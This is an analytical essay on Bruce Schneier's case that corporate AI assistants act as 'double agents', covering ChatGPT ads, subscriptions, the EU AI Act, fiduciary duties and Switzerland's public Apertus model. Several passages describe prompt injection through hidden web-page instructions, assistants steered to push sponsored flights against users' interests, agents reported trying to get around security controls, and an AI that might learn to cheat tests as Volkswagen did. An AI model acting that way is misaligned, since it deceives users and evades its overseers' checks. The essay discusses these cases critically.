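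OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. At the end of August, OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

If OpenAI keeps its promises, ChatGPT isn't a double agent like the one in Schneier's hotel example. A labelled ad outside the answer is closer to the book experiment's paid placement, which had little effect, than to its persuasive chatbots. The 61% figure is therefore not a sound estimate of what ChatGPT's ads do.

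But Schneier also complained about surveillance on the internet, and ChatGPT's ads do depend on what people tell it. OpenAI matches ads to the current conversation, past chats and the user's responses to earlier ads, though users can turn personalisation off. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) that the ad system runs separately from the one that writes replies, but includes a language model that reads the chat and proposes ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, adds that the system interprets what a user wants over several turns and runs auctions. A user may therefore get honest holiday advice in a conversation that also helps advertisers reach them.

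Users also can't easily check whether the advice is honest. Salvi and colleagues point out that outsiders can hardly audit such a system without access to its instructions and logs. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence that the company deserves trust, because participants in Tang and colleagues' experiment gave higher ratings to a chatbot that hid ads in its answers.

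Anthropic has taken the opposite approach with its assistant, Claude. Its policy, set out in *Claude is a space to think*, rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertiser influence on answers, and product placements that users haven't asked for. Anthropic gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads outside the answer would be a problem, because they reward a company for keeping people in conversation when the most useful conversation may be short.

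Anthropic competes with OpenAI and benefits if ads look bad, but its argument about long conversations is still a good one. Anthropic also expects advertising to expand once a company's revenue targets depend on it, and to blur boundaries that were once clear. OpenAI's ads have expanded. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual format that appears while ChatGPT is generating an image. But this expansion doesn't show that OpenAI has let ads change ChatGPT's answers.

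### Do subscriptions solve the problem?

Anthropic says its revenue comes from subscriptions and contracts with businesses. This weakens Schneier's argument, because it means a company can pursue profit without selling influence over its users. A company that depends on subscribers has a reason to keep them happy, and it gains little by favouring advertisers who pay it nothing. Schneier and Sanders partly accept this. They say a trustworthy service is one way for a company to stand out from its competitors, though they doubt whether OpenAI and Anthropic can stay profitable on subscriptions.

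Paying for a service doesn't guarantee that nobody else is paying too. Go subscribers pay OpenAI and still see ads. A company could also take commissions on top of subscriptions, and its customers would leave only if they found out. Anthropic promises only to be transparent about its reasons if it ever needs to revisit its policy. That is better than changing the policy quietly, but it isn't a commitment to stay free of ads.

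The AI company's customer may also be another business. The assistant in the flight experiment belonged to a booking site, and such a site can pay an AI company for a model and then instruct the model to favour certain airlines. The AI company may have no ads in its own chatbot and receive none of the commission. Wu and colleagues conclude that websites and the companies that supply their models should both be responsible for how the websites' chatbots behave. This seems right, and it means a ban on ads in one company's chatbot addresses only part of the problem.

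Schneier's argument therefore works better as a warning than as a prediction. Companies can make double agents cheaply, and many will have a reason to. But some companies' business models give them much less reason, so we can't conclude from the profit motive alone that every corporate assistant will be a double agent.

### When outsiders turn the assistant

In 2025 Schneier added that outsiders can turn an assistant against its user even if the company behind it is honest. Most AI systems will be used where someone has a stake in the result. An AI that advises a government in trade negotiations, for example, is an obvious target for another government. Schneier expects attackers to try first to manipulate what the system produces, then to eavesdrop on it, and finally to disrupt it. These are attacks on integrity, confidentiality and availability, the three properties that computer security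 traditionally protects. He thinks integrity matters most for AI and will be the main security problem of the next decade.

One way to attack integrity is to corrupt the data a model learns from, which Schneier says Russian attackers already do. Another is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material the model will read. For example, a hotel's web page might contain hidden instructions to recommend the hotel. This works because the model can't reliably distinguish information from commands. Schneier compares prompt injection to putting small stickers on a road sign to fool a self-driving car.

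Schneier uses "integrity" broadly, to cover accidental errors as well as attacks, from the time data is collected until it is deleted. By this definition, even the undo button is a simple integrity system, because it prevents accidental loss. He wants research into how to detect integrity failures and recover from them. He also asks whether anyone can build a system with integrity out of parts that lack it, and he thinks the answer isn't obvious.

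Integrity is a different problem from loyalty, and solving it wouldn't get rid of double agents, because a system with perfect integrity can still serve its owner at the user's expense. In the flight experiment, nobody had tampered with anything. The model received the booking site's instructions as the site intended and recommended the expensive flight. In his 2025 summary, Schneier calls the whole matter "much more an integrity problem" than one of confidentiality, which makes this distinction easy to miss.

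The two problems are connected by how models handle instructions. In another test, Maier and colleagues had users tell the assistant to disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines, and sponsored recommendations across the ten open models fell to 3.7%. That is good for the user, but an assistant that users can redirect so easily may also be easy for an attacker to redirect. Developers can train models to prioritise the instructions of whoever runs the service, which should make them harder for others to redirect but may also make it harder for users to override instructions that favour sponsors. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the model that resisted the users' request most, still recommended the sponsored flight 13% of the time. Maier and colleagues think this is because it is especially good at following instructions.

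## Regulating AI companies and building public AI

Schneier doesn't expect competition to produce loyal assistants, because he thinks surveillance is too tempting for companies to resist. In 2025 he added that companies will also under-invest in the security that protects their users. He says that even a web standard like Solid, which lets people keep their personal data in one store and decide which apps can read or change it, won't make the market provide social trust on its own. His own project depends on Solid. He is helping to build an AI assistant based on it, called an "Active Wallet", and early demonstrations were running in 2025.

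Schneier therefore turns to government. Contract law, property law and safety codes let people board a plane or buy medicine without worrying about the details, and he concludes that "the point of government is to create social trust". This is too broad as a theory of government, since a police state can also make strangers behave predictably. His case for regulating AI needs only the narrower claim that a government can check some things customers can't. For example, a patient can't test a pill at home, and someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a hotel can't inspect the chatbot's instructions.

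### The laws Schneier wants

In 2023, Schneier asked for three kinds of law:

- **Transparency:** when a company is using AI, how it trained the AI, and what biases and tendencies the AI has.
- **Safety:** when AI and robots may affect the world.
- **Enforcement:** ways to recognise violations, and penalties large enough to make trustworthy behaviour worthwhile.

In 2025 he added two more:

- **Limits on double agents:** how much AIs may spy on people, and when they may manipulate them.
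- **Minimum security standards:** for the computers that run AI, and for any AI that interacts with the outside world.

The limits on double agents fill an important gap, because a company could disclose everything on the 2023 list and still sell its recommendations. "Sponsored" labels did little to protect readers in the book experiment. But Schneier doesn't define manipulation, and a law would need a definition. The persuasive chatbots in that experiment mostly did what a keen salesperson does, which would be hard to outlaw. It might be easier to ban companies from letting payments affect what an assistant recommends or how it describes the alternatives. An inspector with access to the assistant's instructions and logs could look for violations.

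### Does the EU regulate the wrong thing?

Schneier thinks governments are making "a critical mistake" by trying to regulate AIs and not the humans behind them. He said this in 2023, when he called the EU the furthest along in regulating AI, and again in 2025, after the EU had passed its AI Act. He thinks governments that write such laws make the same category error as people who mistake a service for a friend.

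The text of the *EU AI Act* (2024) doesn't support Schneier. It defines a "provider" as a person, company, public authority or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is a person or body that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The two definitions cover most of the people and companies that Schneier calls AI controllers.

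*Article 16* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage quality, keep documentation and correct faults. Under *Article 26*, deployers must assign competent people to oversee such a system, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. *Article 99* sets fines for breaking these duties at up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For practices the Act prohibits, the limits are €35 million and 7%.

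A narrower version of Schneier's complaint is more plausible. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must put it through a conformity assessment and attach a CE mark, as manufacturers do with toys. This approach is better suited to faulty products than to double agents, which may work exactly as their owners intend. The Act's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* also require providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but not to tell them whom it works for. The European Commission gives chatbots, AI agents and avatars as examples of systems this rule covers.

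Delay is a better reason to criticise the EU. In July 2026 its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of these standards only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month. The rules for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Schneier wants laws whose violations people can recognise, and violations are harder to recognise without agreed ways to test a system.

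### Genies and responsibility

Schneier's criticism of the EU depends on his claim that AIs lack agency because people build, train and control them. In 2026, however, news organisations and researchers reported that AI agents doing ordinary tasks had taken steps nobody asked for, including trying to get around security controls.

In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, Schneier (2026) accepts that AI systems regularly complete tasks in ways their prompters don't want or intend, and that some of this is dangerous. He calls this "genie behavior" and dislikes the phrase "going rogue" because it takes responsibility away from the prompters, who are often the AI companies. He also thinks journalists now call almost anything unexpected "hacking", even when an agent has only obtained public data.

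In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) attributes genie behaviour to how much people leave unsaid when they make a request. An AI doesn't share all of the missing context, so it may follow the request literally but defeat its purpose. A person asked to get coffee knows not to snatch a cup from a stranger or buy a coffee plantation. When one researcher tried to teach a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things, it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back. Schneier compares this to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. He concludes that any goal people specify will be incomplete.

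This makes it harder to claim that people control what AIs do. If no instruction can be complete, a prompter can't rule out every unwanted result. But people can be responsible for things they don't fully control. The law can hold a dog's owner liable for a bite she neither wanted nor expected. Schneier's proposals need only this kind of responsibility, so he could give up the claim that AIs lack agency. The EU similarly defines AI systems partly by their "varying levels of autonomy" but still places the duties on people and organisations.

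Schneier would need to say more about which people are responsible. Someone who asks an agent to book a hotel can't list every shortcut it mustn't take, but the company that trained the agent can test it and restrict what it can reach. Requiring proof of intent would also be a problem. In 2015 Volkswagen was caught cheating on emissions tests because its engineers had programmed cars to behave differently during testing. Schneier thinks an AI asked to maximise performance and pass the tests might find the same cheat without anyone realising. A law that punished only deliberate cheating would then have nobody to punish. His suggestion in November 2026 that AI companies should be liable for the effects of their products therefore suits genie behaviour better than looking for a guilty person does.

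Schneier has given different impressions of how serious a problem AI acting on its own is. In September 2026 he said he was much more worried about human hackers with AI than about AI acting autonomously. In an essay published in November and adapted from an August talk, he wrote that an AI hacking a system on its own is worse than one following orders, because people might never find out. These statements are compatible if the first is about break-ins to computers and the second about systems such as tax codes and financial regulations, where an AI could exploit a loophole unnoticed.

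### The paperclip maximiser

Midas's wish resembles the story of the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that destroys the earth because its makers programmed it to produce as many paper clips as possible. In 2023 Schneier called this "a weird fear". He cited the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who argues that every corporation's business plan is to pursue production single-mindedly, and that fears of AI are basically fears of capitalism. Another science fiction writer, Charlie Stross, calls corporations "slow AI". In 2025 Schneier repeated both comparisons but no longer called the fear weird. He also cited David Runciman's book *The Handover*, which describes governments, corporations and AIs all as superhuman machines.

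Explaining where a fear comes from doesn't show that it's mistaken. People may find the paperclip story convincing because they have seen companies pollute rivers, but the danger could still be real. Schneier's own account of genies has the same structure, since in both a capable system pursues a badly specified goal. They differ mainly in how much damage the system can do before anyone stops it. That depends on how capable AI becomes and how well people can contain it, and Chiang's point about capitalism doesn't help answer either question.

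The comparison with corporations may even make the fear more reasonable. In 2025 Schneier admitted that governments have a lot of trouble regulating slow AI (corporations) and asked why anyone should expect them to manage fast AI. His comparison is a good reason to pay attention to who owns AI now, but it doesn't justify ignoring what AI might later do against its owners' wishes.

### A legal duty of loyalty

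The law makes doctors and lawyers fiduciaries because they need unusual access to the lives of their patients and clients. In 2023 Schneier proposed the "same sort of thing for our data". A data fiduciary would hold personal data under a legal duty to serve the people it concerns. He thought AI assistants made this more important, because they would have so much information about their users.

Schneier said the idea wasn't new. Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor, had proposed treating digital companies as "information fiduciaries" with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to their users. In 2019 the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that at a company that depends on targeted advertising, loyalty to users could undermine the business. They also worried that the proposal would distract from more radical measures,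 such as breaking up dominant companies. Balkin replied that directors' duties to shareholders don't entitle them to break the law, so a legal duty to users would come first.

Balkin's reply seems legally right, since directors can't ignore pollution limits just because dumping waste would raise profits. But a company that depends on advertising would still have a reason to interpret its duty to users as narrowly as possible. A company that relies on subscriptions would have less reason to do so, so a fiduciary duty would probably work best alongside limits on how AI companies earn money.

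The 2025 text leaves out data fiduciaries, which is a pity because Schneier's work on hacking gives a good argument for them. He says that people and AIs can hack any system of rules by following the rules while defeating their purpose, as with tax loopholes. A list of forbidden kinds of spying and manipulation would have loopholes too. A fiduciary's duty of loyalty covers cases that lawmakers didn't foresee, much as a person asked to get coffee understands what the request leaves unsaid.

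The fiduciary duty would have to cover advice as well as data. An assistant can recommend a sponsored hotel to everyone without using any personal information, and a company whose duty covered only data might be free to allow this. Even under a wider duty, courts would have to decide hard cases, such as whether an assistant may recommend the company's other products when they really are the best.

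### What makes an AI public

Schneier's last proposal is public AI, which he wants as a counterbalance to corporate AI rather than a replacement for it. Universities, non-profit groups or governments would build the models, and individuals could run them. His definition excludes corporate models that are free to use or licensed by the government, and even open-source models that anyone can examine and modify. A public model must have political accountability, openness, responsiveness to public demands and universal access, and anyone should be able to build on it.

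Openness needn't mean publishing everything. In 2025 Schneier imagined a medical model trained on everyone's health records, which would have to stay private. He also accused the AI industry of trying to redefine "open source" to allow secret training data. These positions are compatible because he doesn't call the medical model open source. But a public model with secret data would need somebody trustworthy to inspect it on the public's behalf, which makes political accountability even more important.

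Switzerland's Apertus is a good test of public AI. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. Schneier praised it that November at the World Forum for Democracy in Strasbourg. In Swissinfo's *Is Swiss AI a powerhouse for democracy?* he calls it "a platform that anybody can build on" and compares AI to the railways of the nineteenth century, which could have spread power more evenly but made a few people enormously rich. CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 on 24 July.

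Apertus easily passes the test of openness. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, Apertus's developers have published its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), training data, code, methods and alignment principles. Anyone can use the model commercially under its open-source licence.

Apertus comes close to universal access. People can download it or chat with it through a public website, which Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes. Downloading requires an account, an email address and agreement to an acceptable use policy, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. The larger version is harder for an individual to run, since the suggested settings divide it among four processors. The developers have also released 16 compact models for people with less powerful equipment. In *Switzerland's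 open AI model could help guard the web*, Ibrahim (2026) points out that wide access carries a risk, because criminals can use the same abilities that help defenders.

Political accountability is the weakest point. Public institutions build Apertus, but voters can influence it only indirectly, through the politicians who fund those institutions. The developers do respond to feedback from users, but companies collect feedback too. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) says the new version incorporates feedback from the first release, and Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that users of Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, will be able to contribute feedback voluntarily. By Schneier's definition, accountability is the main difference between a public model and an open-source one, so he should say what it requires. It might mean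 giving the public a say in the model's principles, or in how much of the country's computing power it gets. The Swiss are already debating the latter.

### Apertus after a year

People do use Apertus. Swissinfo journalist Sara Ibrahim (2026) reported four million downloads, at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derived versions in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Downloads had passed six million by the end of October, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants*. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but some deployments are substantial. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without relying on a commercial provider. A research programme in Singapore has adapted it for Southeast Asian languages, and journalists in Basel use it to search years of parliamentary transcripts.

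Apertus is much weaker than the best commercial models. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The larger model in that version also did much worse than other open models of similar size at programming, mathematics and reasoning. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions and found that version 1.5 was better, but still less faithful to its sources than commercial models. One of the developers says Apertus isn't meant to compete with the leading companies' models.

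That is a sensible aim for a translation service, but it limits how far Apertus can counterbalance corporate AI. Artificialy also says Apertus lags behind other open models at tasks with several steps, and Ibrahim gives comparing and booking flights as an example. Schneier fears that assistants doing this kind of task will be double agents. People who want an assistant to arrange a holiday will probably still choose a corporate one.

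Public ownership doesn't guarantee a trustworthy assistant either. Ibrahim (2025) reported in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial systems. Openness makes such biases easier to study, but somebody still has to correct them. Public AI also makes an honest assistant easier to build, but because anyone can build on Apertus, a booking site could turn it into a double agent by telling it to favour airlines that pay commission.

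### Can people trust the government?

A government-run assistant can also be a double agent, for example by helping someone apply for benefits while reporting suspicious remarks to the police. Schneier recognises that governments can fail to create social trust, but his essay focuses on the motives of corporations.

The EU's AI Act shows how easily governments can exempt themselves. It doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security. Providers needn't tell people they are dealing with an AI if the law authorises the system to investigate crime, subject to safeguards and except where the public uses it to report crimes. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined. There may be good reasons for some of these exceptions, such as keeping undercover investigations secret. But they leave people less protected from AI controlled by governments,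 which also have the power to arrest them.

Public AI, as Schneier defines it, offers a partial answer. Universities and non-profit groups can build it, outsiders can inspect it, and people can run it on their own computers without sending their conversations to anyone. Antoine Bosselut, a co-founder of Apertus, told Swiss public radio and television that American developers could cut off Switzerland or send all its data to the US government. A Swiss citizen could have the same worry about a chatbot run by the Swiss government. Running an open model at home addresses both worries, but only for people with the equipment and skill.

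It's also doubtful that governments will do what Schneier asks. In 2025 he replied that "they have to", which explains why regulation is needed but not why it will happen. By November 2026 he was more pessimistic. He listed liability, breaking up technology monopolies, taxes and regulation to deal with AI's external harms, and public AI, then wrote, "As long as money controls politics, very little will get done." He suggested some of this might require going outside the market system.

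If Schneier is right about money, the laws he wants most are the ones AI companies have most reason to lobby against. Public AI may be easier to start, because a government can fund it without overcoming the companies' opposition. Switzerland has done so with two universities and a supercomputer. Keeping up with the companies is much harder, and the Swiss model, Apertus, already uses a significant share of the public computing power available to it.
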